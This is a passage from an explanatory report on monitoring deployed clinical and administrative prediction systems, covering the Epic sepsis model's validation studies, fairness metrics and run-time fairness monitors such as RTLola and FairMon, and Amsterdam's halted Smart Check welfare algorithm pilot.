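The naive procedure was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Its speed in the first case was partly luck, because the measured PPV had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the predictions.

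Among the procedures that adjust for clinicians' decisions, the check for overconfidence consistently detected the change best. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two criteria was always better than the other.

Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up. This is because clinicians scheduled fewer follow-up appointments than random assignment did, so the observed data included more patients without follow-up. For the overconfidence check, randomised and observed data gave similar results.

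Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with observed data is a reasonable choice for this algorithm. A hospital would then not need to randomise care. But the simulated change always moved true risks towards 50%, which makes predictions overconfident, so the test suited the third criterion particularly well. The simulated clinicians also based their decisions only on the algorithm's predictions, which guaranteed conditional exchangeability. In a real hospital, the main worry would be whether it holds.

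An alarm from this procedure is also harder to interpret, because it could come from a very small group of patients or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start. A hospital may therefore have to recalibrate its model before using the procedure. Ansari and colleagues note that these tests show only whether performance has changed. A hospital deciding whether to keep a model would also want to know by how much.

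### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for medical records, released a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but also that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

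*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) made the first large comparison with local outcomes, using older records of 38,455 stays in the same hospital system from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could help most. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

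Much of the difference came from what each side counted as an outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that clinicians miss some cases. His team used a clinical definition closer to the one public health authorities use, and ignored scores produced after clinicians had acted.

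The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, which calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. The result depended heavily on when the scores were recorded. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the figure was 87%, and a hospital that monitored only this figure would have thought the model was excellent. The figure fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments in the record.

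Epic released a new version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients, and according to *Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm**, Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the old one at all four, but its results varied considerably:

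| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A threshold that works in one hospital may be wrong for another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

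Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour before having a blood count (last row of the table). These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model couldn't have given a usable warning for them, so the 60% of included cases it caught there is about 42% of all cases.

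The results also depend on whether a hospital counts patients or scores. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and Michigan's patients had a median of 93 scores each. Of the flagged patients there, 13% developed sepsis at some point, but only about one in 69 high scores came within the four hours before it began. The first figure is relevant to a hospital that adds flagged patients to a watch list, and the second to one that sends a nurse to the bedside after every alert.

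Performativity may also have affected these results. Under the study's definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt them to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was limited, because the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level and all four systems were already using alerts from the old model. The definition also creates a selective labels problem, because a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as healthy.

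The old model stayed in use after its poor results were published. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### How many hospitals check their models

In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would develop, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The most detailed figures on monitoring come from a survey a year earlier, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed for the US government. These are the answers from hospitals that used predictive AI:

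| What the hospital did in 2024 | For at least some models | For all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after introducing them | 79% | 58% |

Another 18% didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models after introducing them. The survey relied on hospitals' own descriptions, and only about half of those invited took part. It also doesn't show how hospitals monitored their models, so one that compares alerts with outcomes every month and one that looked at a model once after installing it could both have answered yes.

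The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to do either. Results differed between the four health systems, so these hospitals can't safely rely on results from elsewhere, but they also have fewer cases of their own. Michigan's part of the 2026 study included 1,345 sepsis cases from four months. A hospital with one-fiftieth as many would have 27, and if its model caught 16 of them, the true share of cases it catches could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

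## How can unequal treatment of groups be tracked while a system runs?

The hospitals that reported checking their models for bias may have meant different things by it. Several measures of unequal treatment exist, and they can produce opposite results for the same model. All of them require the operator to calculate figures separately for each group. Operators usually define the groups by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

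### Four measures on one table

In this invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for investigation. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, and 200 of group A's claims and 100 of group B's are incorrect. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the incorrect claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
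| Correct claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Selection rate (flagged, among all claims) | 20% | 15% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, among correct claims) | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, among all claims) | 8% | 9% |
| Error among the flagged (wrongly flagged, among flagged claims) | 40% | 60% |

By selection rate, the model treats group A worse, because it flags a larger share of that group. The false positive rate is the same for both groups, but the false positive share and the proportion of flagged cases that are errors are higher for group B.

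An honest claimant might care most about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of being investigated needlessly. An organisation representing group B might prefer the false positive share, which reflects how many of its members are investigated needlessly. Amsterdam had to choose between such measures for a welfare trial, described in the next section.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) defines equalized odds as similar false positive rates and similar true positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of incorrect claims that the model flags. "Similar" means within a limit that the operator chooses, such as 10 percentage points. Equal opportunity concerns only the people who deserve the good result, so a bank would need similar approval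 rates across groups among applicants who would repay.

The measures also need different data. The agency can compare selection rates on the same day, without any outcome data. If it investigates every flagged claim, it will soon know the false positive share and the error among the flagged as well. The false positive rate is harder to calculate, because the agency doesn't know how many of the unflagged claims are correct unless it investigates a random sample of them. Because of selective labels, a lender can't calculate any of the three error measures without something like the loan lottery in the previous section.

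A gap in selection rates can also come from differences in the mix of cases. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applications for car loans and 40% of those for business loans, for men and women alike. If three quarters of men's applications are for car loans but only a quarter of women's, the bank approves 70% of the men's applications and 50% of the women's overall. Baumeister and colleagues therefore include a measure called conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among similar cases. The operator has to decide in advance what counts as similar, and a bad choice can hide discrimination. For example, if the bank's staff steer women towards business loans, a comparison within each type of loan would not show it.

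### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement in the table follows from simple arithmetic. In each group:

correctly flagged / wrongly flagged = (incorrect claims / correct claims) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

For group A, this is (200/800) × (60/10), or 1.5 correct flags for every wrong one. For group B, it is (100/900) × (60/10), or 0.67. The model flags incorrect claims at the same rate in both groups, and likewise correct claims, but the groups have different base rates (shares of claims that are incorrect), so a larger share of group A's flags are correct.

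If two groups have different base rates, and the model flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each group, then the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly cannot all be equal across the groups. Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one for risk scores, in which the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

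Equal selection rates also conflict with equalized odds when base rates differ. Both can hold only if the model flags correct claims as often as incorrect ones, which makes it no better than selecting claims at random.

An operator can still equalise any one of the measures, and some combinations of them, so it goes too far to conclude from these results, as people sometimes do, that fairness is impossible. If the agency flagged 150 claims in each group, 60 of them wrongly, then the selection rates, false positive shares and error rates among flagged claims would all be equal. But the model would catch 45% of the incorrect claims in group A and 90% in group B.

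The size of the conflict also depends on how much the base rates differ. If 11% of claims in group A were incorrect instead of 20%, 57% of flagged claims in group A and 60% in group B would be wrongly flagged, a difference few people would worry about. A large gap may therefore have another cause, such as a model that works badly for one group.

The recorded base rates may be wrong. If investigators have always looked harder at group A, they will have found more incorrect claims there, even if the two groups make mistakes equally often.

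### Updating an estimate after every decision

Run-time verification is a computer science technique for checking a running program against a precisely stated property, using only the events the program produces. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues applied it to decision systems in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023).

One monitoring method treats a bank's lending as a random process with unknown probabilities. An applicant from group A or B arrives, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and a borrower repays or defaults. The monitor needs no access to the bank's scorecard. The method assumes that the process is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each event depends only on the current state, and that these chances don't change over time.

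The operator writes the property it wants to monitor as a formula. For demographic parity, this is:

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula is the approval rate in group A minus the approval rate in group B. Operators can build other properties by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing such probabilities. After each decision, the monitor updates its counts, recalculates the gap and works out how far the estimate could be from the true value.

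Suppose the bank has made 1,000 decisions per group and approved 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound for each approval rate:

error = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of decisions and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate lies outside the bound. For 95% confidence overall, each group gets half of the remaining 5%, so δ is 0.025 and the margin of error for each group's rate is 4.7 percentage points. The gap is therefore 10 points, plus or minus 9.4. With only 500 decisions per group, the margin for the gap grows to 13.2 points and the interval includes zero, so the bank could not rule out that it treats both groups equally.

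Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it must hold for any sample size and any approval rate. The usual textbook approximation gives margins of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 decisions per group and 6.1 for 500, and both intervals exclude zero. So when a run-time monitor's interval includes zero, it is weak evidence that no gap exists.

Henzinger and colleagues narrow the interval somewhat by pairing the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on, then averaging the differences within pairs. For 1,000 pairs, this reduces the margin from 9.4 to 8.6 points. Pairing doesn't help if one group is much larger than the other, because most of the larger group's applicants have no partner.

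#### Bounds for one moment and for the whole run

The margins above are valid for a single look at the data. For banks that check the data after every decision, *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) also provides wider bounds that cover the whole run, like the confidence sequences described earlier.

The next table applies the formulas for both kinds of bound in Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), *Algorithmic Fairness*, to the gap in approval rates.

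| Decisions per group | Margin for one moment | Margin for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±13.2 points | ±27.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±9.4 points | ±19.6 points |
| 5,000 | ±4.2 points | ±9.0 points |

The bank needs about 880 decisions per group to establish that a gap of 10 points is real if it looks once, and just over 4,000 if it wants to be able to raise an alarm at any time. A bound that holds at one moment is enough for a report on a date fixed in advance, but a dashboard that staff check every morning needs a bound that holds for the whole run.

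Cano and colleagues also distinguish what has happened from what a system tends to do. Counting is enough to establish whether the bank has approved fewer women than men this year, with no margin of error. Judging whether the bank's process favours men does require a margin, because even a fair process will produce some gap by chance.

#### Simulated banks and colleges

Henzinger and colleagues (2025) test the monitors on simulated loan and college admission decisions, using bounds that apply to a single moment. In the college example, they monitor "social burden", the average amount that qualified students have to spend, for instance on private lessons, to reach the admission threshold.

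The monitor needs little computing time or memory. On a 2017 laptop, it took an average of 13 microseconds per update for demographic parity, 22 for equal opportunity and 54 for social burden. It stored between 15 and 46 numbers. Its estimates stayed close to the true values, which the researchers knew because they had built the simulations.

The results were much worse when the monitor could not see everything that affects the decisions. In another simulated bank, it saw each applicant's group and the decision, but not the credit score or other relevant facts. It then needed a known upper limit on the process's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the process. Without that limit, a long run of one kind of case could look like a permanent pattern.

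For the simulated bank, the only available limit on the mixing time was very pessimistic, at about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the estimated gap had almost settled, but the guaranteed interval still ran from −100 to +100 points. Reducing the error to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations. A bank with 20,000 applications a year would need tens of millions of years to collect them. A better limit would help a lot, but a real bank may have no way to find one.

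#### When decisions change the population

A bank's lending decisions can also affect the groups' credit scores. Suppose the bank approves equal shares of the eligible applicants from two groups, one of which has lower scores. If more borrowers from that group default, their scores fall further, and the difference in scores between the groups grows even though the approval rates look fair.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that tracks the difference in average credit scores between groups as it changes. The monitor needs a rule for how each event affects the average. For example, if every repayment adds one point to the borrower's score, one repayment raises the average of a group of 10,000 people by 0.0001 points. Real credit scores depend on much more than one loan, so an operator would struggle to write an accurate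 rule.

Software can also change decisions to keep the gap between groups within a target range. Cano and colleagues call such programs enforcers. A bank that used one would approve or refuse some people because of their group, which may be illegal.

### RTLola and FairMon

RTLola is a language for describing monitors, which researchers have also used for unmanned aircraft and computer networks. A specification names the incoming data, defines new values to calculate from it, and sets a trigger, which is a condition for raising an alarm. Baumeister and colleagues used it to monitor fairness in 2025. In *FairMon* (2026), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues present a tool that adds shorter commands for probabilities and a screen that plots the results. An alarm for a gap of more than 10 points in approval rates between women and other applicants could look like this:

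`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: woman) - approved.prob(given: ¬woman)) > 0.1`

Here `prob` calculates a share, `¬` means "not", and `abs` ignores which group is ahead.

Short specifications are easier to check but can still be wrong. The first example in the FairMon paper is meant to compare true positive rates, as the formula above the code does, but the code compares false positive rates. An operator who copied the code would monitor the wrong measure and get no error message.

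RTLola's monitors do not calculate an error bound. To avoid false alarms at the start, they mix the data with an assumption about what is normal, called a prior:

estimated rate = (approvals + prior × confidence) / (decisions + confidence)

With a prior of 50% and a confidence of 24, the monitor starts as if it had already recorded 24 decisions per group, half of them approvals. If the bank then approves its first two men and refuses its first two women, the observed gap is 100 points, but the monitor estimates 54% for men and 46% for women, a gap of 8 points. But the prior also hides real gaps in small groups. After 24 actual decisions per group, the estimated gap is still only half the observed gap.

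#### The 2025 tests

Baumeister and colleagues first simulated a company that hired half of its male applicants and a fifth of its female applicants. With a threshold of 10 points, the monitor raised alarms constantly from about time point 85. It raised none for a company that hired half of each group.

The researchers also simulated universities that assign students to seminars, to see how the settings affect the number of alarms. Their comparison included a lottery and an algorithm that tries to keep acceptance rates equal. With a threshold of 10 points and a confidence of 80, the lottery caused 187 times as many alarms as the equalising algorithm. With a confidence of 30, it caused only about six times as many. The researchers treat a strong contrast as desirable. But a lottery favours nobody, so its gaps are due to chance, and an operator looking for discrimination would regard those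 alarms as false.

Their real data came from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, countered that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both sides could be right because of the incompatibility result.

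Baumeister and colleagues replayed the 2013 and 2014 cases in order and monitored equalized odds. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so the monitor could not count any false positives for the first two years. It then detected the difference between groups in less than a month. The researchers consider the two-year wait a minor drawback for a tool in long-term use. That seems too generous, since courts would have been using the scores throughout.

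RTLola performed the same checks faster than two databases. One of them, SQLite, took more than 100 seconds to monitor conditional statistical parity with 500 applicants. FairMon adds convenience more than new abilities, for example by cutting the specification for true positive rates in the COMPAS example from 30 lines to 13.

#### Moderation on Google Play

FairMon can also read the EU's public database of moderation decisions by online platforms. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to compare how much of the Google Play Store's moderation was automatic in different languages in December 2025. The share stayed above 90% for Italian and English, but for German it often fell below 80% and rose to almost 100% at weekends.

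The researchers suggest the store may have too few moderators fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern fits a staff shortage, but the data doesn't show whether automatic decisions were worse than human ones. The platforms also report the data themselves.

Getting the data took much longer than analysing a single decision. In one test, downloading a day's 5.5 million records took almost two hours. Restricting the request to the 380,000 relevant Instagram records cut this to eight minutes.

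### When nobody recorded the group

All these monitors require data on which group each person belongs to, and operators often don't have it. In the US, for example, lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants about their race, whereas mortgage lenders have to record it. An operator without this information has three main options, each with its own errors.

#### Asking people

Self-reported data is usually the most accurate for those who answer, but not everyone does. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and sends everyone a questionnaire after the decision. Men answer equally often whatever the decision was, but 70% of the approved women answer and only 50% of the refused ones. The approval rate among women who answered is then 58%, so the measured gap is less than 2 points when the real one is 10. Asking before the decision would prevent this error. Applicants might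 worry that their answers will count against them, so the bank should keep the answers away from the people and software that make the decisions.

#### Inferring the group from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method in the US, estimates a person's ethnicity from census data. It starts with the ethnic mix of people with the same surname and adjusts it for the neighbourhood. If 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, but members of group A are twice as likely to live in her neighbourhood, the weights are 0.6 for group B and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for group A. Her estimated chance of belonging to group A is then 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%. The method assumes that within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

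Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make gaps look smaller. If two groups are of equal size and the method assigns 20% of each to the wrong one, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. The measured gap shrinks further when one group is a minority. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and the error rate is the same, more than two thirds of the people labelled B actually belong to group A, and the same 10-point gap is measured as less than 3.

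Mistakes that aren't random can exaggerate a gap instead. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and the bank approves 60% of group A. Half of group B live in poorer areas where most residents belong to that group, and the bank approves 45% of them. It approves 55% of the other half, who live in mixed areas, so the true gap is 10 points. If the method correctly identifies the first half but counts the other half as group A, the measured gap is about 13 points.

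An operator can test a method of guessing ethnicity on applicants whose ethnicity it knows, but those applicants may differ from the rest. The method also links every applicant to a guess about their ethnicity, which they may find intrusive even if nobody uses the guess in the decision.

#### Using data held by someone else

A third party, such as a statistics office, may already hold the protected attributes. The operator can send it the decisions, and the third party matches them with its records and returns only totals for each group, so the operator never sees an individual applicant's ethnicity. Run-time monitors suit this arrangement because they don't need access to the model, and Henzinger and colleagues suggest using them as independent watchdogs.

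Matching fails for some people, especially those who have recently moved, changed their name or entered the country. If these people are also more likely to be refused a loan, the gap will look smaller than it is. The third party's categories may also be out of date, and it may have to withhold or blur totals for small groups to protect privacy. Where the law permits, self-reports collected before the decision seem the best option for regular monitoring, with matched data used occasionally to check who didn't answer.

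### What the monitors assume

The guarantees for the basic monitors hold only if the system stays the same, which Henzinger and colleagues note excludes retraining. If a bank treats two groups equally from January to May and a new scorecard introduces a gap of 10 points in June, the average gap since January is still less than 2 points at the end of June. FairMon can restrict the calculation to a recent period, but the result is less certain because it is based on fewer cases. A CUSUM chart of the gap would be better suited to detecting the change.

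No monitor can predict long-run fairness without some assumption about how the system behaves. Cano and colleagues prove this with a process that always produces one result until an unknown date and always produces the opposite result afterwards. The monitor can't determine whether the switch is still to come, however long it has been running.

Many examples in this research also assume that outcomes arrive immediately. Cano and colleagues point out that the classic loan example even assumes the bank learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A real bank doesn't learn this, and it would have to solve this "selective labels" problem before it could monitor equal opportunity.

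The decisions may not be independent either. If a seminar has 20 places, accepting one student reduces the other applicants' chances. RTLola lets the operator adjust the prior for the number of places and applicants, but this adjustment does not provide an error bound that accounts for the competition.

These monitors compare groups, so they can miss unfairness to individuals. A bank could approve 60% of both men and women and still give different answers to two applicants with identical finances. It could also treat men and women equally on average but refuse too many older women. Checking combinations of attributes would help, but two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands already make 30 groups, some of them very small.

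Staff still have to find the cause of a gap. Applicants in one group may have lower incomes, the scorecard may rely on an input that works badly for them, or loan officers may override its recommendations in one direction. Every measure leaves out people who never appear in the data. If a branch discourages women with modest incomes from applying, its approval rate for women may even rise.

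## What does a trial on live cases reveal that earlier tests did not?

Most of the monitors described so far apply to systems already deciding real cases. An operator can also introduce a new system in stages and measure what happens at each stage. Such a trial on live cases can show what staff do with the output and whether the system handles current applications better than the process it replaces, which tests on old data can't. But the system's mistakes during the trial affect real people.

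### Four kinds of trial

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to choose which applications its investigators examine, a job that caseworkers do now.

In a shadow run, the software scores every new application, but caseworkers still choose which ones to investigate and never see the scores. The agency learns whether the data feeds work, how many applications the software would flag, and how often it agrees with the caseworkers. That agreement doesn't measure accuracy. If the software flags 120 applications and the caseworkers flag 70, with 40 in common, the agency won't know whether the software's other 80 deserved an investigation unless someone reviews them. A shadow run also can't show how staff would react to a score. Applicants face almost no risk, although the agency still processes their data. The agency also pays for the extra work.

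In a limited pilot, the system's output affects real decisions, but only in one office or for a few months. The agency sees whether staff trust the flags and whether investigators can keep up with them. The applicants in the pilot bear the risk, often without being asked. Some effects also outlast the trial. The Dutch agency for asylum seekers is testing an algorithm that decides where refugees settle, and ending the pilot would not move the people already placed. Researchers quoted in Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* warn that the algorithm risks discrimination.

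A gradual release might start with 5% of applications, then move to 20%, then to all of them, and stop if errors pass a limit. This limits how many people a fault can hurt, but people in the early stages bear the risk for those who come later. Early stages can also be too small to reveal rare faults. If the software wrongly blocks payment on one application in 1,000, a first stage of 500 applications has a 61% chance of containing no such case.

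In a randomised comparison, a lottery assigns each application to either the software or the caseworkers. The two groups of applications differ only by chance, so a large difference in results must come from the process, including how staff respond to the software. The software's errors affect the applicants assigned to it, while the rest remain exposed to the caseworkers' errors. The method needs many cases and becomes less reliable if caseworkers who see the software's flags start flagging similar applications in their own group. A gradual release can double as a randomised comparison if a lottery picks the applications for each stage.

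### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, though a flag didn't itself mean a refusal.

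The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The inputs did not include sex or nationality. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold that suits the training data can therefore be much too low for live applications.

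By a rough calculation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94, not 0.56, to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating. This assumes that half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications are worth investigating, and that applications worth investigating look the same in both sets, as do the rest. The odds for a live application are then the model's odds multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27, which shrink to 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The 7% is the rate at which caseworkers flagged applications, so the true share may differ. The training cases had also presumably looked suspicious to somebody already, so the model had learned little about ordinary applications.

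### The check without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no effect on the applicants, so this was a kind of shadow run on past cases. To measure bias, the city compared false positive shares across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly selected. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers' own errors, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

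Lighthouse Reports says the original model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants, but doesn't give the counts. The smallest groups that fit all its percentages are 345 non-Dutch applicants, 61 of them wrongly flagged, and 1,599 Dutch applicants, 219 of them wrongly flagged. With these counts, the ratio of the two rates is 1.29, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 1.7, so even this first gap is borderline. The counts are uncertain because Lighthouse Reports doesn't specify which data set the percentages describe. About half of the applicants in that data set were worth investigating, which looks more like the training data than ordinary applications.

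The city reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western training cases and 50 of 100 Western ones are worth investigating, an average of 55%. Counting each non-Western case worth investigating as 0.92 of a case and each of the others as 1.125 lowers that group's share to 55%. Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 raise the Western group's share to the same level. The reweighted data gives the model less basis for associating high risk with inputs that are common among non-Western applicants.

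The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Men remained at a disadvantage, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but the incompatibility result in the previous section does not support a claim that strong.

The city appears to have judged the new model on the same applications that had revealed the problem, so the good result is weaker evidence than a good result on fresh applications would have been.

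### The live pilot

In the pilot, Smart Check labelled all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's own Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. An enforcement employee checked each flag before anyone began a full investigation, so a wrong flag didn't always lead to a home visit. Other staff could still refer applications that the model had passed.

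The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but their number rose. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers used to pick. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants.

The threshold calculation would predict the excess flags, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the problem. The new gaps are harder to explain. On nationality, the reweighted model went from almost no gap in the earlier check to a gap against Dutch applicants. This is usually described as a reversal, but that description compares the reweighted model with the first one. On sex, the reweighted model's own gap does seem to have changed direction.

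### Could chance explain the reversal?

The published articles don't give counts or confidence intervals for the groups in the pilot, although Lighthouse Reports put the underlying totals online. The table below assumes 800 women and 800 men and shows how certain a 22% gap would be for different total numbers of wrong flags.

| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the ratio |
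|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 36 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| 10% | 88 | 72 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| 20% | 176 | 144 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 30% | 264 | 216 | 1.1 to 1.4 |

Chance could explain the gap between women and men unless the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants, and more than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, so caseworkers probably flagged around 4% of applicants wrongly. The model's rate would have had to be five times as high, which is possible with such a low threshold, but the published accounts don't show that it was.

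The nationality gap is even harder to judge because the articles don't give its size. If 18% of applicants were non-Dutch, as in the reconstructed figures, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, Dutch applicants would have to be about 60% more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged for the gap to be statistically significant by the usual test.

Comparing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm, just as repeating a test every week does. The journalists divided applicants in eight ways, by sex, citizenship, age and parenthood, which would make the risk 34% if the divisions didn't overlap.

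The pilot was too small to show whether the model wrongly flags women more often. The interval from 0.9 to 1.6 is compatible with equal treatment and also with women being 60% more likely to be wrongly flagged. If 10% of applicants were wrongly flagged, a pilot of this size had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true gap of 22%.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The whole project ended in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

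Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, gave a more cautious reason, which fits the numbers better. He said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about twelve more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 5,000 to 6,000 applications. A four in five chance of detecting a 22% gap would require about 7,200, again assuming 10% were wrongly flagged. His request was statistically reasonable, but it would have meant testing a model the city already suspected of bias on several thousand more welfare applicants.

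The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It considered the algorithm disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city's register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use, but still describes the model as better than staff at selecting applications and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims predate the pilot, and its results don't support them.

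### The missing comparison

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications. Both accounts may be partly right, because the register describes an employee who checked the model's flags, which is different from a caseworker selecting applications without knowing which ones the model flagged.

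The city could still compare the pilot with the caseworkers' earlier results, and must have done so to conclude that the model was no better. But the applicants may have changed in the meantime, and the people who checked the flags may have changed their standards.

The loss matters most for judging bias. In the earlier check, caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that did worse in the pilot. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to those caseworkers, which may have reduced bias or increased it. Weeks before the decision, in a letter about algorithms in general, the city's executive had agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023)).

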